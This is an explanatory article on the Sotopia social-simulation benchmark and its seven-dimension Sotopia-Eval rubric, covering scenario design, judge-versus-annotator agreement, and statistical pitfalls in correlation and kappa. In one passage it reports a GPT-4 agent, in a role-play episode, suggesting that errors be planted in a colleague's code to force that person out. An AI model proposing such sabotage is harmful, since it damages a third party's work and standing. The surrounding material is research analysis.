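# Sotopia-Eval and other multi-dimensional rubrics for scoring social behaviour in AI agents

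## How Sotopia produces conversations to score

Sotopia is a simulated environment for testing the social skills of language models. Two agents each play a fictional character with a private goal to pursue in conversation. An agent is usually a model but can also be a person. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the environment together with Sotopia-Eval, a rubric for scoring each agent after the conversation on seven dimensions: goal completion, believability, knowledge, secret keeping, relationship, social rules and material benefit.

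Many older tests of social skill ask a model questions about a written situation. Zhou and colleagues wanted an interactive test, and one of their results suggests that interaction matters. Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, roughly matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on standard written tests of language understanding, but its average score in Sotopia was lower on every dimension.

### Several aims at once

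Unlike an arithmetic problem, a conversation between two people who want different things usually has no correct answer, or at least none that a third party could write down beforehand. The conference version of the Sotopia paper (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) opens with a sample episode in which two friends are camping on a cold night with one blanket. William's goal is to keep it for himself, and Mia's is to get him to share. William says he isn't comfortable staying that close to her. Mia puts on more clothes and moves away.

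If we only count successes, William gets one and Mia gets none. But William may also have damaged a friendship, which a success rate would not record. If Mia had succeeded, the rate would not show whether she persuaded him kindly or nagged him until he gave in. A rubric with separate dimensions can show what harm an agent did, whether or not it achieved its goal. The developers make roughly this argument on the Sotopia project website, where they write that a "winning rate" cannot capture everything people care about in an interaction.

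The best approach also depends on the listener. If the goal is to get a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls, Zhou and colleagues suggest that an appeal to good manners might work on a partner who values conformity, while a caring partner might respond better to hearing how the texting makes the speaker feel.

A big advantage of success rates is that a program can sometimes check them. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built scenarios for this purpose, such as two neighbours dividing a $240 bill for a fence. Each agent writes down the plan it thinks they agreed on, and a program checks that the two records match and respect each side's private limits. A language model then checks that the conversation supports the plan. Of the conversations rated 8 or more out of 10 for goal completion, 36% failed this combined test,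 so a rating can miss a clear failure. But the program needs hard facts, like a spending limit, and the blanket scenario offers very few.

### One episode: the sale of a phone

An episode is one complete interaction. Before it begins, Sotopia puts together a task consisting of a scenario, two characters and a goal for each character. One scenario in Zhou and colleagues' study is the sale of a phone.

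Both agents can read the scenario, in which somebody is selling a new Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. The seller bought six of them for a company that turned out not to need them, and will give a better deal to anyone who takes more than one. In one episode the buyer is Giselle Rousseau, a 21-year-old art student, and the seller is Zane Bennett, a 38-year-old graphic designer. Each has a goal that the other cannot see. Giselle's is to buy at a target price of $454, and Zane's is to sell at $610. Each agent is also told that it will receive a penalty for a price much worse than its target and a bonus for a better one.

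The buyer's target comes from CraigslistBargain, a dataset of haggling over classified ads. For the seller's target, the developers drew a random markup and divided the listed price by one plus that markup. Here the markup is about 6.6%, since 650 divided by 1.066 is roughly 610.

No price meets both targets. At $532, halfway between them, each side misses its target by $78. The agents can also change what they are bargaining about. In another excerpt from this scenario, on the Sotopia website, GPT-4 offers to pay $550 for one phone if a second costs only $400, which comes to $950 for two, or $475 each. It's hard to say how well that offer serves a buyer who wanted one phone for $454, but the evaluator still has to give the episode a score.

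**Characters.** Each agent gets a profile with a name, age, gender, pronouns and occupation, along with personality traits, moral and personal values and a style of making decisions. It also contains a piece of public information and a secret. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, and the researchers fixed the ones that were unrealistic or contradicted themselves. One character, a police officer called Sasha Ramirez, has covered up a crime that her brother committed. In one episode Sasha is a prison inmate who has to persuade another inmate to confess, and the model playing her gives away the cover-up in its opening lines. (Sotopia combines characters and scenarios fairly freely, so a police officer can end up in a death-row scene.)

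How much of each other's profile the characters can see depends on their relationship. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information. Strangers see none of the profile. Some scenarios, such as a family dinner, also require a particular relationship.

The agents take turns in a fixed order. According to *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up about training models in the environment, an agent sees the scenario, its own profile and goal, the visible part of its partner's profile and the conversation so far at each turn. It responds with a type of action and its content. It can speak, communicate without words (by smiling, for example), take a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave. All of this is text, so a physical action such as a hug appears as a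 short written description.

The episode ends when one agent leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose that limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. A later version of the environment, described in *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), drops the fixed turn order and allows larger groups.

In the phone episode, a person played Giselle, who points out that a shop would charge about the same and include a warranty. Zane comes down to $620 but adds that this is "slightly above my target price", revealing that he would accept less. Giselle then offers $400, arguing that a buyer can't know where the phones came from or whether anyone has tampered with them. GPT-4 played the same role less shrewdly, sometimes opening with its actual target of $454, so further haggling could only raise the price above it.

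An agent's instructions give it a lot of freedom. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) prints instructions for the agent to try its best to achieve the goal in a way that fits the character, and to keep the conversation natural. The agent may leave if it has achieved its goals, feels uncomfortable, gets bored or has some other reason.

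Technical choices also affect how episodes end. Chen and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.8-Flash in two set-ups with the same goals and permitted actions. In the first, it ran as an ordinary chatbot. In the second, it sent each action as a "tool call", the format models use to operate software, and could keep its earlier private reasoning. The share of episodes that hit the turn limit fell from 24.0% in the first set-up to 3.1% in the second, and the share in which the model chose to leave rose from 52.4% to 77.9%.

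### The original study and Sotopia-hard

Zhou and colleagues made 90 scenarios and 40 characters. For each scenario they picked five pairs of characters, which gives 450 tasks. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios from material in older datasets. Sixty cover everyday social situations, and the other 30 come from classified-ad haggling and a game about finding mutual friends. The researchers checked every scenario by hand and threw out 10%.

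The researchers ran every pairing of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b-chat and MPT-30b-chat on every task. An agent's score depends partly on its partner. In one mutual-friend episode, for example, GPT-4 kept asking whether Llama-2 knew its friends, Llama-2 never answered, and both failed. Later studies often use the same partner throughout so that their scores are comparable. Speaking order may also affect scores, so *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) runs each task twice with a fixed partner to balance the order.

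Testing people is slow, so for that part of the study Zhou and colleagues wanted a small set of difficult tasks. They measured difficulty as a gap:

difficulty = (highest plausible score of any model) − (lowest plausible score of GPT-4)

"Highest plausible" means a model's average on the task plus three standard deviations, and "lowest plausible" means the average minus three, with both kept within the scale. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Suppose some model could plausibly reach 10 out of 10 on a task, while GPT-4 averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. GPT-4's lowest plausible score is 2, so the gap is 8. If GPT-4 averaged 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap would be 3.5. A task therefore counts as hard if GPT-4 does badly on it or does well only some of the time.

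The 20 tasks with the largest gaps became Sotopia-hard. People then played these tasks in 20 episodes with each other and 40 with GPT-4, without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4. On goal completion, scored from 0 to 10, people averaged 6.15 with human partners and 5.95 with GPT-4, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 with human partners. People also used fewer words, averaging 16.8 per turn compared with 45.5 for GPT-4.

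Later papers count the hard set differently. Wang and colleagues refer to 14 hard tasks out of 90, so they must be counting scenarios. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) also has 14 hard scenarios, while *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) has 70 hard tasks out of 450. The figures of 14 and 70 are consistent, because Chen and colleagues describe 70 character pairings across 14 scenarios, or five for each. The most likely explanation is that the original 20 tasks came from 14 different scenarios and later researchers included every pairing for each one, but this is a guess, as Zhou and colleagues don't say.

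The 14 scenarios were originally selected by scores alone, mainly those of one model from 2023, though *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as selected for conflict, ambiguous intentions and subtle social norms. The scenarios may well have those features. Newer models score much higher on them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 7.92 on goal completion, even without reasoning before it replied. The comparison with GPT-4's 4.85 is loose, because GPT-4o was both the partner and the judge in the newer experiments.

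### A language model as judge

Zhou and colleagues paid human annotators $12.40 an hour, and each episode took them 10 to 15 minutes, so one reading cost about $2 to $3. This becomes expensive over hundreds of tasks and many pairs of models, so most scores come from a judge, a language model that reads the finished episode and fills in the rubric.

The judge works from the same instructions as the annotators. For goal completion, it must restate the agent's goals, analyse how far the agent achieved them, write out its reasoning and then give an integer. The other dimensions follow a similar pattern. With seven dimensions and two agents, one episode produces 14 integers, each with a written explanation. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 so that the scores would be stable.

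Suppose Giselle pays $500 for the phone, $46 over her target. The instructions have no table for converting that difference into a score. One reader might give a 7 because the discount was good, and another a 4 because the price was still above the target. The judge's score could vary in the same way, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge, while Kang and colleagues use Qwen3.8-Max, so an 8 in one paper may not mean the same as an 8 in the other.

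### Two measures of agreement

How well a judge matches human scores varies by dimension. Researchers usually report the match as a Pearson correlation and often report agreement between raters as kappa.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one set goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1. If annotators give three episodes 2, 5 and 8, and the judge gives them 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1, because every 3-point rise in the annotators' scores comes with a 2-point rise in the judge's. If the judge had given 4, 8 and 6, the correlation would be 0.5.

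In the first case the judge's average is 6 and the annotators' is 5, but the correlation is still perfect. A judge can be consistently too generous without lowering the correlation. That does little harm when the aim is to rank episodes, but it matters a lot when the aim is to find out whether an agent deserves an 8.

Kappa starts from how often raters agree and allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

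kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators mark ten episodes as "secret kept" or "secret leaked" and agree on eight. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Kang and colleagues' study, two judge models agreed on 90.0% of their pass-or-fail decisions, with a kappa of 0.78.

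Kappa statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Randolph's kappa treats every category as equally likely. Zhou and colleagues use it for their annotators after merging the 11-point scales into five bands, so chance agreement is one in five. Cohen's kappa, which Kang and colleagues use, bases the estimate on how often each rater picks each category. The two kappas can differ greatly when one answer is very common. Suppose two annotators each report a single leak in the ten episodes, but they pick different episodes. They agree on eight of the ten episodes but on neither leak. With two categories, Randolph's version puts chance agreement at 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.6. Cohen's version puts it at 82%, because both annotators say "kept" nine times out of ten, and kappa drops to about −0.11.

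## The seven dimensions and their scales

Every dimension in Sotopia-Eval has an 11-point scale, but the scales cover three different ranges, so the same number can be the best possible score on one dimension and the worst on another. For their *SOTOPIA-π* study, Wang and colleagues gave annotators a worked example scored on each dimension. In the example, Donovan wants his friend Noah to watch a comedy film with him. He adapts his case to Noah's replies and offers to buy him a boba tea, and Noah agrees. Donovan's secret, which never comes up, is that he released classified government information online.

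| Dimension | Range | Meaning of 0 | Donovan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | little or no progress | 9 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | not believable at all | 9 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | nothing learned | 2 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | no change | 3 |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | no gain or loss | −1 |
| Secret keeping | −10 to 0 | no secret revealed | 0 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | no rule broken | 0 |

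### Three kinds of range

A scale from 0 to 10 measures how much of something there was. A scale from −5 to 5 measures a change, which can be positive or negative. On a scale from −10 to 0, an agent starts at 0, the best score, and can only lose points.

Zhou and colleagues justify the penalty-only scales in a footnote, saying that agents should keep secrets and follow social rules as a baseline. This makes sense for social rules, since few people would give a buyer credit for not robbing the seller. It works less well for secrets, because an agent that fends off several probing questions gets the same 0 as an agent whose partner never asked.

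An agent can also protect its secret-keeping score by saying very little. In the original runs, MPT-30b-chat had the lowest average for goal completion (4.10) and the best for secret keeping (−0.07). GPT-4 had the highest for goal completion (7.62) but averaged −0.14 for secret keeping. The gap of 0.07 is far too small to show that MPT was better at keeping secrets. If it was, that is possibly because it often struggled to keep a conversation moving and so had fewer chances to reveal anything.

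Scores on the penalty-only scales cluster near the top. On social rules, which is scored from −10 to 0, the judge's averages for the four models ranged from −0.11 to −0.07. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which follows agents over long series of episodes, found little variation between episodes in any dimension except believability and goal completion, so it concentrated on those two.

Later papers don't always copy the ranges correctly. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* lists material benefit as 0 to 10, and *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) gives limits for the overall score that imply the same range. On that scale, Donovan couldn't get −1 for buying the tea. Both papers refer readers to the original judge instructions, so the error may be in the write-up and not in the scoring.

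### Goal completion, believability and knowledge

**Goal completion** is the extent to which an agent achieved the goals the environment gave it. Zhou and colleagues cite the sociologist Max Weber for the idea that goals are the main drivers of behaviour. A 10 means complete success, and the annotators' training examples help to interpret lower scores. In one example, a 9 is accepted for Miles, who wanted to start a romance with Emeralda and got her contact details and a plan to meet.

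In another example, Naomi wanted to share a blanket and didn't manage it. According to the note beside the example, a goal that the agent hasn't achieved gets a 0, but an agent that tried or got part of the way should get a positive score. So Mia, in the blanket episode, could still earn a point or two for asking. A low score on this dimension can mean a small success or a decent attempt that failed.

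Some goals also have a stretch version. In one training example, Miles buys a BMW at his target price. In the note, the target is the standard goal and the lowest possible price is the stretch goal.

**Believability** is how natural and realistic the agent's behaviour seems, and how well it fits the character's profile. The dimension comes from a 2023 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues of "generative agents", characters that language models play in a simulation of everyday life. The judge first checks whether the agent behaves naturally, looking for three common faults: confusing its own identity, repeating somebody's words or actions for no reason, and being too polite for the situation. The judge then considers whether the agent's actions are consistent with its personality and values.

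Wang and colleagues showed their annotators how much such faults should lower a score. In one conversation, the characters kept seeming to wrap up and then carried on, and one of them repeated a line. An 8 was a good score for that conversation. Another annotator gave a 1 because of a single repetition, which was much too harsh.

A third annotator gave a 3 because a 50-year-old school principal wouldn't plausibly push a tired friend to stay up. Under the guidance, this is also a mistake, since a logical inconsistency should lower the score by at most 4 points. The rule is slightly awkward because the second step seems meant to cover exactly this kind of behaviour, yet an agent can behave quite implausibly and still get a 6 if nothing else is wrong.

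**Knowledge** covers what the agent learned. Zhou and colleagues justify it by human curiosity, citing psychologist Steven Reiss's 16 basic desires and Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory of motivation. The judge lists the information the agent gained, then considers whether it was new to the agent and important.

The paper's definition refers to an agent's ability to "actively acquire" information, but none of those steps involves checking whether the agent did anything to get it. A character whose partner volunteers a useful fact can score as well as one who asked a clever question.

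High scores are supposed to be rare. One annotator gave a 10 to a buyer who had learned about a car's mileage, condition and recent maintenance. According to the guidance, this is an overestimate, even though the information mattered to the purchase. A character who learns nothing should score 0, but Donovan's example gives him a 2 with the written reason that he doesn't appear to gain any new information.

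### Relationship and material benefit

**Relationship** measures whether the interaction brought the characters closer or drove them apart. Zhou and colleagues base this dimension on the need to connect and belong, again citing Maslow, along with the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who studied incentives for helping others. The judge first identifies the characters' relationship before the conversation, then how it changed. The judge also assesses whether the agent's social status or reputation suffered or improved.

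In the training examples, the ends of the scale are reserved for extreme cases. A 5 means something like strangers becoming best friends, and a −5 means that the relationship is completely destroyed and the two will never speak again. One annotator gave a 5 because the characters "reached a mutual agreement", which was corrected to a 0 or a 1. By that standard, Donovan's 3 looks high, because he and Noah were already good friends and only settled on a film and a cup of tea. The two sets of training materials come from different studies, so their annotators may have learned slightly different scales.

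The scale measures change in the relationship, not how good it is, so two old friends who stay on warm terms and two strangers who remain indifferent to each other both get a 0.

For **material benefit**, the judge analyses what the agent stands to gain or lose, including short-term benefits such as money and food and long-term ones such as jobs and stock. Zhou and colleagues connect this dimension to utility in game theory, citing a 2006 paper by Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm on a poker-playing program and a 2017 paper by Tom Burns and colleagues on sociological game theory.

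In one training example, Ethan gets an Italian pizza and a dessert out of a conversation, which earns only 1 point for financial or material benefit. Annotators should consider both the real-world value of a gain and its importance to the character, so the same pizza could presumably be worth more to someone who hasn't eaten for two days. In another example, William gets medical attention but faces an ambulance bill. Annotators should score only the financial or material side, because health doesn't count.

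Purchases are harder to score. If Giselle pays $500 for the phone, which the seller listed at $650, she may be $150 better off, or she may have gained nothing because the phone is worth about $500. The instructions don't set a baseline, so the two readings could produce different scores.

### Secret keeping and social rules

For **secret keeping**, the judge has to identify any "secret or secretive intention" that the character wants to keep, decide whether the character kept it, and list anything the character revealed. This covers more than the secret in the character's profile, so a judge could reasonably take off points when Zane hints at his target price in a negotiation. A score of −10 means that the character revealed a critical secret or intention.

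Zhou and colleagues cite Reiss for the desire for privacy, and Gilpin and Sandholm's poker paper for the point that leaking a secret often hurts the person who leaks it, as showing your cards would. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that revealing a secret can build trust.

Annotators see both characters' full backgrounds and goals, so they can tell when a casual remark has given a secret away.

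**Social rules** include social norms and laws. The paper's example of a norm is that speaking loudly in a library is rude. The paper cites no source for its definition of social rules, though its introduction refers to the sociologist Erving Goffman on norms and expectations that may conflict.

The scoring instructions are narrower than the definition. Zhou and colleagues ask annotators and the judge whether the agent violated any "moral rules or laws", which might not include talking in a library. But the annotators' examples count bad manners. Ethan keeps negotiating after Ava offers him the pizza and dessert, and an annotator deducts a little because he should have given in out of respect. According to the guidance, that deduction is appropriate for a minor breach, but a −8 for Oliver, who took more than his fair share when dividing up some possessions, is too severe because −10 means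 a felony.

The judge's instructions contain none of these examples, so the judge has to infer that a pizza is worth 1 point and that greed is much less serious than a felony. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a description for each part of a scale. For example, a relationship score between −5 and −3 meant a significant decline with growing conflict or detachment. This didn't bring the judge's scores closer to the annotators' and, if anything, moved them slightly further apart. They describe no similar test of the worked examples, so it's unclear whether those would have helped.

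### When dimensions conflict or overlap

Eli, another character in the annotators' examples, reveals a secret affair and affirms honesty in the relationship. The guidance endorses an annotator's explanation of why this helped the relationship. But the affair was a serious secret, so Eli should also lose points on secret keeping for revealing it.

The evidence that secrets bring people closer is weaker than the rubric might suggest. Zhou and colleagues cite Jaffé and Douneva (2020), a research plan with one small pretest in which 94 people imagined a woman telling them about a job offer. They felt closer to her if she presented it as a secret rather than as news (4.85 against 4.30 on a 7-point scale), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

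The finished research, *Secretive and close?* (Jaffé, Douneva and Albath, 2023), had mixed results. In the first of three studies, people listened to recordings of a friend's phone call. They reported a bigger increase in closeness when the friend called the information a secret, but showed no significant difference on a second measure, which used pictures of overlapping circles. In the second study, which is the closest to what a judge does in Sotopia, people read about two others sharing a secret and judged the effect on the pair's relationship. Again, the difference wasn't significant. In the third study, people said they would rather share neutral information than secrets with a new classmate, whether they wanted to create closeness or distance.

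Jaffé and colleagues also studied confiding in someone other than the person the secret was kept from, so their results don't tell us much about Eli if he is confessing to the partner he cheated on. A judge could plausibly decide that the confession saved the relationship or ended it.

In some Sotopia tasks, the goal itself contains a conflict because each character must reveal a secret without letting the other know whose it is. Wang and colleagues compared models on these tasks using ten combinations of characters and relationships. GPT-3.5 almost always presented the secret as its own, often in the exact words of its profile. GPT-4 was more skilful and attributed the secret to "a friend of mine" or a story it had heard. A model the researchers had trained to imitate GPT-4 usually didn't mention the secret.

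The silent model would get full marks for secret keeping but would miss half of its goal. GPT-4's approach is harder to score, because the judge has to decide whether a secret has leaked if the listener thinks it belongs to somebody else.

Goals can conflict with manners as well. Ethan's persistence might have got him a better deal, but it lowered his social rules score. In the Sotopia-hard episodes, people stuck to their goals more than GPT-4 did. When the task was to agree on music, for instance, GPT-4 tended to suggest that each person pick a few songs, while people held out for what they wanted. People who played with GPT-4 beat it on goal completion but averaged −0.60 on social rules, while GPT-4 lost no points there. Only the difference in goal completion was significant, so this isn't firm evidence of a trade-off. Determination also doesn't have to come across as rude, since people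 playing with each other did at least as well on their goals and lost only 0.10 on social rules.

Politeness poses a similar problem, because it may help a relationship but too much of it makes a character less believable. The relationship score also leaves out most of the effect on people outside the conversation. In an episode on the Sotopia project website, two characters discuss a third person they both dislike, and GPT-4 suggests putting errors into the person's code so that the person loses confidence and steps down. Planning this together might bring the two characters closer, and only the social rules score would clearly penalize it.

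An agent can sometimes avoid the conflict. When a friend asked GPT-4's character to take a turn at driving on a road trip, the character suggested pulling over for a rest instead of refusing outright. Some trade-offs are also small. Donovan lost 1 point of material benefit for the tea and scored 9 on his goal.

Other dimensions overlap, so one success can count twice. If Giselle talks the seller down by another $50, she gets closer to her target and keeps more money, which should raise both goal completion and material benefit. In one of the extra tasks that Wang and colleagues generated for training, a character has to apologise after a misunderstanding and repair a friendship, so success almost by definition also improves the relationship. In the mutual-friend game, the name of a shared friend is both the goal and new knowledge.

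The amount of double counting therefore depends on the scenario. A good deal in a haggling task counts towards two dimensions, while getting your way in a task about choosing music may count only towards the goal dimension.

### How the partner affects an agent's scores

Believability, secret keeping and social rules mainly concern what the agent does. An agent can keep its secret and obey the law however badly its partner behaves. The other four dimensions mostly concern what the agent ends up with, which also depends on the partner. For example, Giselle can't buy a phone if the owner won't sell it, or learn anything from a partner who doesn't answer.

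Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered the scores of stronger models, as in the mutual-friend episode with GPT-4 and Llama-2. They suggest that both characters do worse when communication breaks down because most of the scenarios are basically cooperative.

The partner can affect which model scores higher. GPT-3.5's lead over Llama-2-70b-chat didn't hold when the partner was MPT-30b-chat. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because MPT was much weaker than the other models.

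*SOTOPIA-π* has more detailed figures because Wang and colleagues had annotators score both sides of each conversation. GPT-3.5 always played one character, and different models played the other. Three of these partners were versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. One was trained on its own best conversations, another on conversations by GPT-4, and the third on both.

| GPT-3.5's partner | Goal: GPT-3.5 | Goal: partner | Relationship: GPT-3.5 | Relationship: partner |
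|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.98 | 2.89 | −0.54 | −0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 5.25 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on its own conversations | 4.13 | 3.32 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-4's | 4.86 | 3.55 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on both | 5.55 | 4.29 | 1.13 | 1.27 |

GPT-3.5's average score for goal completion went from 2.98 to 5.55. If we saw only those numbers, we would probably think they came from different models. Each average covers only 28 episodes, so small differences in the table don't mean much, but this one is large.

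Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to better-trained partners being more likely to reach an agreement that satisfies both sides. That fits the comparison with untrained Mistral-7B, where both characters did badly, but it fits GPT-4 less well. GPT-4 achieved more of its own goals than any other partner did, yet GPT-3.5 did worse with it than with another copy of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also outscored all three trained versions of Mistral-7B. The trained versions may have been good at finding agreements or may have given in more easily, and we can't tell which from the goal scores alone.

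The relationship scores on the two sides are close in every row, as we would expect if annotators were scoring something the two characters share. This makes the dimension a poor measure of either agent on its own. If a rude partner spoils the conversation, the patient agent will probably get a low relationship score too.

The other dimensions only partly fit the division between conduct and outcomes. GPT-3.5's average score differed between its best and worst partners by 2.57 points on goal completion and 1.67 on relationship, but by only 0.36 on social rules and 0.05 on secret keeping. These results fit the division, though secret-keeping scores hardly vary in any comparison. But believability, which is supposed to measure the agent's own behaviour, differed by 0.94, more than either knowledge (0.81) or material benefit (0.46). GPT-3.5's believability was lowest when its partner was untrained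 Mistral-7B, perhaps because it is hard to sound natural when the other character isn't making much sense.

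## How closely GPT-4's scores matched human scores

Most Sotopia scores come from a language model acting as judge, so they are only useful if the model scores episodes roughly as people would. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023, using a June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 is now very old for a language model, but few later studies seem to have compared a judge's scores with human scores on all seven dimensions.

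### The annotators

Models played both characters in 180 of the 222 test episodes, and a person played at least one in the other 42. Two annotators read each episode and scored both characters on every dimension, with a written reason for each score. They didn't know which characters people had played. The researchers averaged the annotators' scores and compared the averages with GPT-4's scores.

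The researchers recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Of 235 workers, 43 passed a paid trial. Workers failed if their scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own, and two researchers also read the workers' reasons for their scores. Later, the researchers reviewed the quarter of each batch with the lowest agreement. If the reasons didn't follow the guidelines, other annotators scored the episodes again.

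These checks probably removed a lot of careless work, but they also selected people who read the rubric the way its developers did. For example, someone who scored a free pizza as 4 points of material benefit might not have passed. The study therefore tests how well GPT-4 matches trained readers of the rubric, who may score conversations differently from most people.

### Agreement on each dimension

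The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the annotators' scores, then two measures of how well the annotators agreed with each other. The kappas were calculated with each scale divided into five bands.

| Dimension | Correlation with GPT-4, characters played by models | Correlation with GPT-4, characters played by people | Annotators' kappa | Annotators' pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
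| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 92% |
| Material benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 97% |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 95% |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 79% |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Secret keeping | 0.22 | none | 0.95 | 77% |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. For goal completion, GPT-4's scores explain about half of the variation in the annotators' scores (0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50). The share is about 20% for believability and 5% for secret keeping.

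Whether 0.71 is a good result depends on how closely two people's scores would correlate, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports agreement between people, but for a different rubric. Its judge's scores correlated better with the average of 16 experts' scores than the experts' scores did with one another. That comparison favours the judge, because averaging 16 people's scores removes most of the individual quirks that lower the correlation between two experts.

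Agreement with human scores also depends on which model does the scoring. In a pilot study, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores matched human scores better than those of any other model they tried. Llama-2's correlation with human scores was only 0.24 for goal completion and 0.05 for knowledge. It had no correlation for secret keeping or social rules, probably because it gave every agent the same score.

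When people played the characters, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores rose from 0.33 to 0.42 for social rules and fell by only 0.07 for relationship. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that the correlations "drop significantly on all but one dimension", with goal completion as the exception, and their conference slides make a similar claim.

The sample was also small, with at most 84 characters played by people across 42 episodes. By a rough significance test, only the fall in material benefit is too large to be explained by chance. People also played only the Sotopia-hard tasks, while the episodes between models came from the full set, so the harder tasks might explain some of the falls.

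Zhou and colleagues suggest using GPT-4 cautiously to score models on some dimensions, and using it to score people only on goal completion. This advice is still sensible, although the study is too small to show that GPT-4 is worse at scoring people than at scoring models on most of the other dimensions.

There is no correlation figure for secret keeping when people played the characters, probably because a correlation can't be calculated when one set of scores never varies. GPT-4's average for these characters was exactly 0, the top of the scale, so it must have given every one of them a 0. The human annotators must have seen at least one leak, since their average for people playing with other people was −0.50.

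### High agreement with a low correlation

On secret keeping, the annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95, but GPT-4's scores had a correlation of only 0.22 with theirs. GPT-4 may be missing leaks that are obvious to people, but these two figures aren't enough to show that.

Suppose a judge and an annotator each score 100 agents on secret keeping. The judge takes points off two agents for leaking a secret, and the annotator takes the same number of points off two different agents. Their scores match for the remaining 96, but the correlation is about −0.02 because they never penalise the same agent.

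With five bands, chance agreement under Randolph's kappa is 0.20. If the penalties are large enough to fall outside the top band, we get:

kappa = (0.96 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.95

These two raters have the same kappa as Zhou and colleagues' annotators, even though they never identified the same leak. Their kappa is high because both gave most agents a 0. Cohen's kappa would be about −0.02, like the correlation.

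The correlation is also a problem, because it depends on very few cases. If the judge and the annotator had flagged one leak in common, they would have agreed on 98 agents instead of 96, and the correlation would have risen from −0.02 to 0.49. If they had flagged both leaks in common, it would have been 1.

Leaks seem to have been rare in the real data. The annotators gave GPT-4 an average of −0.27 for secret keeping. If a typical leak lowered the score by 5 points, about one character in 19 leaked something, so the figure of 0.22 could depend on a few episodes. Zhou and colleagues mark it as statistically significant, but the usual test isn't very reliable when nearly all the scores are the same.

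Other rubrics have this problem too. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the judge and the experts sometimes both gave scores near the top of the scale, which left little variation for a correlation to measure.

It would be more useful to know how often the judge found a leak that annotators had found, and how many of its penalties were false alarms. A random sample of episodes contains far too few leaks to measure this well. Researchers could write episodes with deliberate leaks, some obvious and some subtle, and count how many the judge catches.

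### Low agreement with a high correlation

The relationship scores have the opposite pattern. GPT-4's correlation with the annotators was fairly good at 0.56, but the annotators' kappa was only 0.16, the lowest of any dimension. That kappa implies that two annotators put the same character in the same band only about 33% of the time. Even with three wide bands, roughly "worse", "about the same" and "better", they agreed only 47% of the time.

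This can happen if annotators notice the same things but use the scale differently. One might give a pleasant chat a 1 and another a 3, which puts the two scores in different bands. If both annotators give much lower scores when the characters quarrel, their scores will still rise and fall together, and so will the average. Relationship scores may therefore be good enough for comparing groups of episodes, but a 3 for a single episode doesn't mean much.

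Zhou and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement as moderate, with an overall kappa of 0.503. This is the average of seven kappas, and those for secret keeping, social rules and material benefit raise it a lot. The other four average only 0.28. On two of the three dimensions with high kappas, most agents probably deserve a 0, so annotators can agree without making difficult decisions.

Agreement between annotators also depends on the number of bands. For believability, the kappa is 0.45 with three bands but 0.20 with five, so annotators often agreed that a character was broadly convincing but agreed less on how convincing. For secret keeping, the kappa is about 0.95 in both cases, as we would expect if nearly all of the scores are at or near 0.

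Pairwise agreement, shown in the last column of the table, ranks the dimensions very differently from kappa. Relationship has the lowest kappa but the second-highest pairwise agreement (95%), while secret keeping has the highest kappa but the second-lowest pairwise agreement (77%). Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they calculated pairwise agreement.

The 95% for relationship can't be the share of exact matches, because identical scores always fall in the same band and only 33% of relationship pairs share a band. A looser definition of a match, such as scores within two points of each other, could explain the 95%. But secret keeping should then also have a very high match rate, because 96% of its pairs share a band, and scores in the same band differ by at most about two points.

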